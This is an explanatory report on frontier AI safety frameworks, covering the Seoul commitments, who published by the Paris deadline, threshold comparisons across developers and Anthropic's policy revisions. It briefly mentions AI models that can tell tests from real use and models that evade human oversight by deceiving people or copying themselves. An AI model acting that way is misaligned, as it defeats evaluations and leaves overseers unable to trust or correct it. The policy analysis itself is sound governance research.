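# Published frontier safety frameworks as an international minimum requirement for AI developers

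## What a frontier safety framework is and what an international floor would ask of it

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it expects from its most capable models, how it will test for them, what safeguards it will then apply, and who in the company decides. The first one appeared in September 2023 as a voluntary policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

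The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that build on these frameworks. That raises the question of whether a duty to publish a framework could be the core of an international floor, meaning a minimum set of duties that every participating jurisdiction imposes on AI developers and may exceed. People usually want a floor because they fear a race to the bottom, in which companies or governments weaken safety rules to avoid losing business to less strict rivals.

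### What the document contains

A framework starts from a list of risks. Almost all of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Half cover automated AI research, where a model does the work of AI researchers and so brings on all the other risks sooner. A few companies add large-scale manipulation or loss of control over the model. For each risk, the company describes a threat model, which is a plausible path from the model's abilities to the harm.

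Somewhere on that path the company sets a risk threshold, the level at which it must act. OpenAI, in the 2025 version of its framework, set its "High" level for biology at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind defined its equivalent in terms of additional expected harm, which someone has to estimate before anyone can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. xAI, the developer of Grok, set a numerical threshold, which is unusual. Its model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions could check that, but the figure measures how often the model refuses, and a model that refuses may still know a great deal. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that aviation and nuclear power use explicit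 quantitative limits on risk, while most frameworks have none.

The next part of a framework is its tests, which the field calls evaluations. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the thinking behind frameworks, describes why they are difficult. The ideal test for a weapons threshold would give a group of novices the model and some laboratory equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test. Companies can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick but much easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close. Testers also have to draw out the model's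 best performance with good prompts and tools, because careless testing makes any model look safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence than it used to be.

If a model reaches the threshold, the framework prescribes mitigations: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and restricting who may use it. The framework treats security separately because it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can train away the refusals and bypass all the safeguards on the company's own service.

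The remaining parts of a framework are its governance procedures and its rules for revision. Governance procedures set out who assesses the risk, who decides on release and who checks the decision. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the threat models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that many frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. All twelve companies say that they will update their frameworks over time, which is sensible in a field this young but also leaves each company free to change its own commitments.

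A separate document, the model report, records how the developer applied the framework to a particular model, including test results and safeguards. Companies usually publish it when they release the model and call it a "system card" or "model card".

### One entry, written out

Most of these parts come together in an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will wait until they are. The entry below is invented and is more exact than most real ones.

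| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into a fully patched company network and copy the customer database without human help. |
| Test | Before release, and every three months afterwards, security engineers give the model standard hacking tools and one attempt at each of ten replica networks. Five successes mean that the model has the capability. Two successes trigger the safeguards. |
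| Required safeguard | Only customers whose identity the company has checked may use the model for security work, and a filter blocks such requests from everyone else. An outside team must fail to get past the filter in 200 hours of trying. The company stores the weights so that a criminal group could not steal them. |
| If the safeguard is not ready | The company does not release the model, or withdraws it if customers already have it. If the storage is not ready, training stops. |
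| Decision | The head of security signs. Only the board can overrule, and it must publish its reasons within ten days. |

Suppose a new model gets into three of the ten networks. The model does not yet have the capability as the company defines it, but it has passed the lower trigger, so the safeguards apply. The gap between two and five is a margin for error, because the engineers may have missed a better way of prompting the model and the next version may be only weeks away. Now suppose the outside team gets past the filter after forty hours. The company cannot release the model until a better filter holds for the full 200 hours, even if it misses the date it gave its investors.

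Stelling and colleagues describe this structure as a pair of thresholds. When a model's measured risk reaches the first, the developer must bring its measured protection up to the second. Ideally, the company bases both thresholds on a stated risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Without a stated tolerance, a reader can see that the company requires 200 hours but cannot judge whether 200 is enough.

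Part of the appeal is political. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same entry, since it commits the sceptics to little more than paying for the tests. But if the last two rows were replaced with a sentence saying that the company "may consider" delaying release "as appropriate", no conduct could ever breach the entry. Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most of the twelve frameworks, including in passages on pausing development.

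### Publishing, following and meeting a minimum

Discussions of these laws often confuse three duties: to publish a framework, to follow it, and to make it meet a minimum standard. A company that publishes the invented entry on its website and then releases, without any filter, a model that broke into six networks has met the first duty but not the second. A rival might set its threshold at ten networks out of ten and promise only to "review" its safeguards at that point. It could publish and follow that framework without protecting anyone, and only a minimum standard would require it to do more.

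California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It also lists topics the framework must address, including thresholds, but lets the developer choose where to set the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about content. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

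A stricter minimum would set the threshold levels themselves. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out such levels in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and their results are a fair guide to what is feasible. For automated AI research, they propose that every company act once a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They applied this test to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 44 points a year on a composite index of test scores, against an earlier trend of about 16. This was 2.7 times the trend, so the model stayed below the threshold. For cyberattacks, they reached a provisional figure that depends heavily on their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too weak to support any number.

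For AI research, they compared the thresholds of the three leading companies and took the least demanding as the common minimum, reasoning that all three had already implicitly accepted it. A floor built this way can stop companies from weakening their commitments further, but it doesn't require any of the three to do more than it has already promised.

Anterola and colleagues think a race to the bottom is driven by thresholds that outsiders cannot compare or audit. A company adopts a weaker trigger and claims to be as careful as everyone else, and its competitors feel pressure to match it. Publication alone helps outsiders compare thresholds, but not audit them, and it may also speed up the race. OpenAI takes account of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible, and several other developers also measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling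 and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. A company that reasons this way would have a reason to lower its safeguards when it reads that a rival has done so.

### Why a published framework is the candidate

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) makes the plainest case for making publication the common core, and proposes the idea for use at the "federal, state, or international level". It argues that leading companies already have frameworks, so a law would standardise existing practice. Evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a government that wrote them into statute would be enforcing obsolete ones. A legal duty to publish would also stop companies from withdrawing documents that they now publish by choice. Anthropic has made the same point about California's law, which it says keeps companies from quietly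 abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies.

Anthropic is an interested party, because a law that copies what it already does would require little new from it while binding its competitors. Still, the argument about technical detail holds up well against the attempt to set common thresholds. If independent researchers cannot find a defensible number for biological risk, a treaty conference is unlikely to do better. Developers know their models best, and a framework lets them fill in details that legislators cannot, but they also have a reason to keep their commitments light, since they must carry them out.

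Companies can also revise their frameworks faster than any parliament can revise a law, which is a real advantage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was already rewriting its framework after its Astra model came near the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. But when a model approaches a threshold, new knowledge is most useful and the temptation to move the threshold is greatest. A rule that allows quick revision allows it whether the company has learned something new or has given in to that temptation.

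Anthropic had proposed that developers publish their frameworks, but by June 2026 it considered transparency alone insufficient. In its advice to governments, it kept the duty to "develop, publish, and follow" a framework and also asked for outside evaluators and some means of blocking or deterring the release of dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five questions

Laws and voluntary promises that all mention a "framework" can differ in almost everything that matters. Five questions bring out the differences.

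1. **Who must publish?** Most laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, often written as FLOP. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it tracks capability roughly. Anthropic would cover developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, and it concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Geography matters as much as size. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, still listed six companies that had made the Seoul promise and published nothing, among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

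2. **What must the document contain?** A law may ask for a list of topics, for thresholds that someone could measure, or for thresholds at a set level. The less it asks, the more countries could agree to it, and the less their agreement would guarantee.

3. **Can an outsider tell whether it was followed?** The invented entry would leave a trail: a count of networks, a number of hours, a signature. An outsider needs wording that specific and also a model report that gives the results. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard outside audit exists.

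4. **Who can check and punish?** With publication alone, the checking falls to journalists, researchers and competitors, who can embarrass a company but cannot demand its test logs. A regulator may have the power to demand them, an auditor may have a contract to read them, and a court may be able to impose a fine. Two countries could adopt the same text and differ completely on this point.

5. **Can the company weaken it alone?** Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced the commitments of seven developers through twelve revisions of their frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added, so it does not show that the frameworks shrank overall. Where the company had published some account of the revision, a reader of that account could not clearly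 identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient reading. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures are soft, though the tilt towards weakening held when other models repeated a sample. California and the EU both require companies to explain their revisions. Neither requires them to list each commitment that changed.

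## The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was voluntary. It is still a useful test of an international minimum requirement to publish, because every company had the same task and deadline, and anyone can check which companies met the deadline.

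Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the commitments drew on all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The summit asked the rest of the industry to do what its leading companies were doing by choice. Anthropic later argued for a legal duty on the same grounds.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They promise to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I). They also promise to set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated (II), explain which mitigations will keep the risk below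 them (III), say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome is accountability, for which companies promise to follow those five paragraphs and assign staff and resources to the work (VI). The third is transparency to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

The strongest promise is in Paragraph IV, where companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

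The signatories did agree to some constraints on how they chose thresholds. They would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and keep the thresholds in line with any relevant international agreements. They would also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. The closest thing in the document to a minimum standard is a footnote that lets them define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

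In Paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether the exception applies. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, but only as appropriate. On a plain reading, the exception covers evidence that a company is following its framework, such as test results or the reasons for a release, but not the framework itself, which the companies promised without qualification to publish. Paragraph VIII is weaker still, committing companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance.

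The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they announce the change and give reasons. The commitments include no provision for monitoring progress or for consequences if a company misses the deadline. They apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it is not covered, and no one is assigned to settle such a dispute.

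*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly welcomes the text as the best available short of every company adopting one specific framework. Its main objection is that the eight paragraphs do not capture where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are good enough, which matter most and are hardest to write into a commitment. The paragraphs also leave a gap on internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work, including AI research, without releasing it. The post predicts that people might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless framework.

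### Who signed and who published

Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. The official page for the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated to add organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Comparing the lists shows that the four were the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

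In December 2025 METR's index listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung's was a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Six signatories had published nothing:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, in China
- Mistral AI, in France
- Inflection AI, in the United States
- the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates

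*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, which is consistent with METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. METR had judged those two companies more favorably in March 2025, describing their documents as similar to the others.

The table below compares the dates of the twelve frameworks with the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The earlier dates come from METR's *Published company policies*, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) and the reference list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.). Several of the later dates are inferred from the names and web addresses of files METR linked to in March 2025, and three are only the latest possible dates.

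| Company | First published | Against the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a "beta" | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Before Seoul, with a second version in the week before Paris |
| Naver | 2024 | Before |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | Days before |
| G42 | 6 February 2025, from a time stamp in the file's address | Four days before |
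| Amazon | Probably 9 February 2025, from the file name | Probably the day before |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Same month, exact day unclear |
| Microsoft | By 19 February 2025 | Unclear |
| xAI | Draft, in a file dated 20 February 2025 | That copy is nine days after the summit, but there may have been an earlier one |
| Magic | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Unclear |

The best evidence that the Paris deadline had an effect is that so many companies finished their frameworks at about the same time. Meta, G42, Amazon and Cohere all produced documents in February 2025, xAI had a draft that month, and Microsoft had published by the 19th. This timing is hard to explain without a common deadline. The Seoul commitments did not prompt the first three frameworks, which already existed.

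xAI's document was thin even for a draft. The company outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" and named tests that it intended to run. By December METR was listing it without the word "draft".

No company that had missed the deadline published a framework later in 2025. METR counted twelve frameworks in March, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same number for May, and METR listed the same twelve companies in December. Neither Zhipu nor the Technology Innovation Institute had published one. The UK government had named these two ahead of the full list when it announced the commitments, presumably to show how far the agreement reached beyond the United States. Seventeen Chinese developers did sign separate domestic voluntary commitments in 2024, which included a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

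All the large American developers that signed published a framework, while five of the six signatories that published none are based outside the United States. The commitments carried no penalty, so the only pressure on a company was embarrassment, which probably works best where journalists and researchers are already asking to see the framework. An international minimum requirement would also have to work in places where they aren't asking.

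### How outsiders graded the result

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, assessed the sixteen original signatories in its "Seoul Commitment Tracker" and announced its findings on 19 February 2025. It judged that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It also gave letter grades for quality, based on its own opinion of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

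ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, classes four of the ten companies as having complied in part and six as having fallen short. The six are probably Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung, because they are the only original signatories for which METR lists no framework of the promised kind.

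Six companies had done everything they promised, but none of them earned more than a B-minus. The Midas Project complained that thresholds were vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. If so, six may be too high a count, because the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model has breached a threshold, and that often isn't possible when the threshold is vague.

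METR's March 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks does not grade them, but it allows a rough check against paragraphs II and IV. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight, and conditions for halting development in seven. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count of nine may slightly understate compliance, since the Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds. The frameworks covered different risks. Cohere's dealt with risks to its business customers, including malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are mostly unlike the severe risks the companies had discussed in Seoul.

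The two assessments differ on Meta, which has all three elements by METR's count but failed at least one component in the tracker. Meta's wording gives some reason for doubt, because it promised certain security protections only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and the second condition could excuse almost anything. Google DeepMind qualified its commitments differently in its second version, from about the same time. It described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

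The Seoul text does not make the promise conditional on what competitors do. Still, Google DeepMind's caveat is a fair description of the race to the bottom from a company taking part in it. The company reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer applies them. If that is right, separate voluntary promises will always be weaker than they look, and the caveat is a better argument for a binding minimum requirement than for excusing the company.

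The tracker mostly assessed documents because outsiders had little other evidence. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Nobody was regularly checking whether the other signatories kept their promise in paragraph VI to adhere to the commitments.

Later evidence about paragraph IV came in July 2026, when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest AI Safety Index, in which a panel of reviewers grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. They gave failing grades both to xAI, which had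 published a framework, and to Mistral, which had missed the deadline. So people did notice weak frameworks, contrary to the forum post's prediction, but this did not keep the commitments in place.

### The governments' own promise

The companies had said they would align their thresholds with international agreements and take input from their governments. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks.

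The ministers already had two risks in mind. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also recognised their own role in setting up domestic frameworks to manage these risks and in promoting credible outside testing. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

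The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as countries agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together to decide where risks become severe. The ministers' own wording was more cautious. They stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. But in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called international agreement on red lines for AI development vital.

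Before the Paris summit, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked for a progress report on the companies' frameworks. They argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summits' credibility depended on participants keeping the core promises they had made at the earlier ones. An early draft of the Paris declaration partly met this request. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported that governments committed in the draft to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. In the final version they only "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

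The weaker wording was in place before any leader arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy of the declaration dated 7 February, uses it and does not contain the word "threshold".

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even the Paris declaration. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, objected that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". More than half of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are American. China signed the Paris declaration, though it had not signed the Seoul ones.

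Companies that missed the deadline faced no consequences at the Paris summit. Mistral, the only French signatory, had no published framework, yet Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described visitors sitting through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups. That is one outlet's hostile account, but the conflict of interest is real and not unique to France. A government that wants its national champion to succeed is badly placed to enforce a promise that company has broken, and an international minimum requirement would normally rely on such governments for enforcement.

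Experts discussed thresholds in Paris, at a session that the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD organised during the summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion, which brought together people from nuclear power and aviation and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the European Union's AI Office and several other bodies. The American aviation regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Participants thought a similar limit would be hard to set for AI because frontier models keep changing and have little accident history, and because they are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Some countered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

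Participants found that developers' frameworks overlap in the risks they cover, which suggests that a shared list of risks would be fairly easy to agree on. Agreeing on thresholds is harder, because deciding how safe is safe enough is partly a value judgement, and participants warned that a precise number can hide this. The published summary proposes no common threshold. It ends with open questions for researchers, including what actions should follow if a model crosses a threshold, which sixteen companies had already answered in Seoul almost nine months earlier.

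## What the published frameworks commit companies to, and how companies have revised them

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the framework. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had a schedule for evaluations, and nine had conditions for halting a release, though these were not always the same nine companies. Eight had conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Six companies had all nine elements, and they were the same six that already had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition in METR's March comparison.

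An international minimum requirement limited to what all twelve share would contain no thresholds and no duty to stop. METR also counts generously, because it records whether a company addresses a subject at all, so a vague sentence counts as much as a precise rule. The nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much the companies had actually committed to.

### Scores from 8% to 34%

Stelling and colleagues published the SaferAI study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, they gave a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute specific entries.

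Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and added these up. A company that copied the best existing practice everywhere would score 54%, three times the median. The results vary across the study's four dimensions:

| Dimension | Best existing practice combined | Median company | Gap |
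|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 points |

The governance figures are encouraging for anyone who wants a legal minimum. The companies' combined commitments already cover three quarters of the study's governance criteria, and measures such as appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit require no new science. Risk analysis is harder. Even a law requiring every company to match the best of its peers would bring them to only 39% of the study's criteria in that area.

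The low scores come largely from four gaps. The first is risk tolerance, on which every company scored below 25%. Companies mostly describe the limit with adjectives. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind refers to "expected harm at severe scale". An outsider cannot work out from these phrases how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance would make later weakening easier to spot, because the company would have to change the figure.

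Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. They test for set categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for noticing anything else. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about OpenAI in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's framework applies to a danger only if the company has identified a plausible, measurable, severe and new threat whose harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A danger that builds up slowly or is hard to measure could fall outside it.

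The study found that for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, companies typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards. Companies put off other decisions too. In 2025, Anthropic expected to require a stricter standard, called ASL-4, for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and planned to explain what that standard involved "in a future update".

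The last gap is independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Even at Anthropic, the chief executive, who perhaps has the strongest commercial reason to proceed, makes the final decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

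Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether commitments were present more than whether they were good, and much of the scoring relied on judgement. The benchmark adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance, which had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, is also the first author of the paper that supplied the benchmark. So a median of 18% does not mean that companies are doing 18% of what safety requires. The 54% is harder to dismiss, because at least one company has already made each commitment that counts towards it.

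Anthropic's 34% presumably belongs to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced two months after the study appeared.

### One threshold in three frameworks

A requirement that every framework include a biological weapons threshold would be most useful if the same model crossed the threshold at every company. The table compares the lower biological threshold at the three leading developers. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's definition is from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, and its security standard is from version 3.1.

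| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help achieves | They can create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | They can create known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm at severe scale, in reference scenarios |
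| Compared with what | Not stated here; version 2.2 used online resources from 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company must do | Maintain or improve its current protections, including filters, access controls and security measures | Withhold the model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and secure it during development | Apply mitigations, including a security standard called Level 2+ |

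Suppose a model can coach a biology graduate through producing a known pathogen but can't help spread it. Under OpenAI's framework, this model crosses the threshold. Under Anthropic's, it arguably doesn't, because the model must help people both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's 2025 framework was inconsistent on this point. Its main table read "create/obtain and deploy", while its appendix read "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under Google DeepMind's framework, the answer depends on how much harm the staff expect, and therefore on whether their scenario assumes the attacker can work out how to spread the pathogen without the model's help.

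The upper thresholds differ even more. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can use connected laboratory equipment to make a regulated agent with no human involved. Anthropic's upper threshold covers only novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and made a known agent could therefore reach the top level at OpenAI but only the lower one at Anthropic.

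It would also trigger different duties. At "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release. At its own upper threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its current protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, probably including security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, but does not promise to reach that level itself.

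The three companies may behave more alike than their documents suggest, since all use some mixture of filters, monitoring and security. But a regulator who knew only that each company had published a biological threshold and was following it could not tell whether the three were equally careful.

### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

What Anthropic recommends has differed from what it promises since February 2026, when the company rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Earlier revisions had made the policy less specific. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams sacrifice quality for frequency. It also replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and removed a fixed sixfold safety margin because the science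 could not support a precise figure. In May 2025, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that could help novices make weapons, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the more likely danger.

Each of these changes came with a plausible technical reason. The 2026 rewrite went further by removing the promise the policy was based on.

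| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To publish goals and risk assessments, and to carry out the company's own plans |
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of models at least as capable | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
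| Lowest threshold for automated AI research | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | The model can replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is released | A risk report every three to six months, and separate analyses of some individual models |
| Outside checks | A roughly annual review of whether the company followed its procedures | The same, plus outside review of some risk reports |

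Anthropic gives its reason at the start of the new policy: the overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

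Anthropic had already raised this idea in a footnote to version 2.2. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. This was an exception to a firm promise in 2025, but Anthropic built its whole 2026 policy around the same reasoning.

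An appendix to the new policy shows how the remaining promises depend on competitors. Suppose Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely. The appendix does state that Anthropic may still pause and would strongly consider it.

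The AI Safety Index panel counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The warning from Stelling and colleagues about measuring risk against competitors also applies here, because every developer can use Anthropic's argument at once. If each company waits for proof that the others are careful, none of them has to act first. Anthropic answers that a promise to pause unilaterally might do no good, and it may be right. It is at least more candid in the new policy about what it would do under pressure. But outsiders could also hold the company to its old promise, which was useful whatever the promise's effect on total risk.

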